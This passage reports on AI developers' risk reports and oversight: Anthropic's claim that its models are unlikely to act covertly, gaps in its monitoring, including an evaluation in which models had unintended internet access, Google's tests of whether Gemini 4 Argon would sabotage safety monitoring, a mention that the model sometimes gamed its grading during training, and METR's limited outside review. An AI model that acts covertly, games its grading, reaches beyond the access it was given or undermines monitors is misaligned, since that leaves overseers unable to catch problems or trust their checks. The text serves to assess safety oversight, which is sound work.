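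Anthropic still relies on noticing problems. The first main claim in its risk report is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and the report rates the overall risk as low. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the individual arguments pointed to "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it was uncertain about them. thezvi doubts that the company would notice problems in time. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended internet access, and Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

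Anthropic's response partly supports this criticism. At the end of August, the company announced that it had extended its monitoring to most other kinds of internal work by its leading agents. This should shorten future delays, but it also means that monitoring was less complete in April, when the company argued that someone would probably notice.

According to Google's October report, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The test result is reassuring, but it can't show what copies of the model will later pick up from one another.

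Outside reviewers have had little chance to check. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reviewed Anthropic's August claims about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. To test whether anything had spread between copies, reviewers would need the agents' dated notes and messages, like those the wiki's operator provided for OpenAI's agents.
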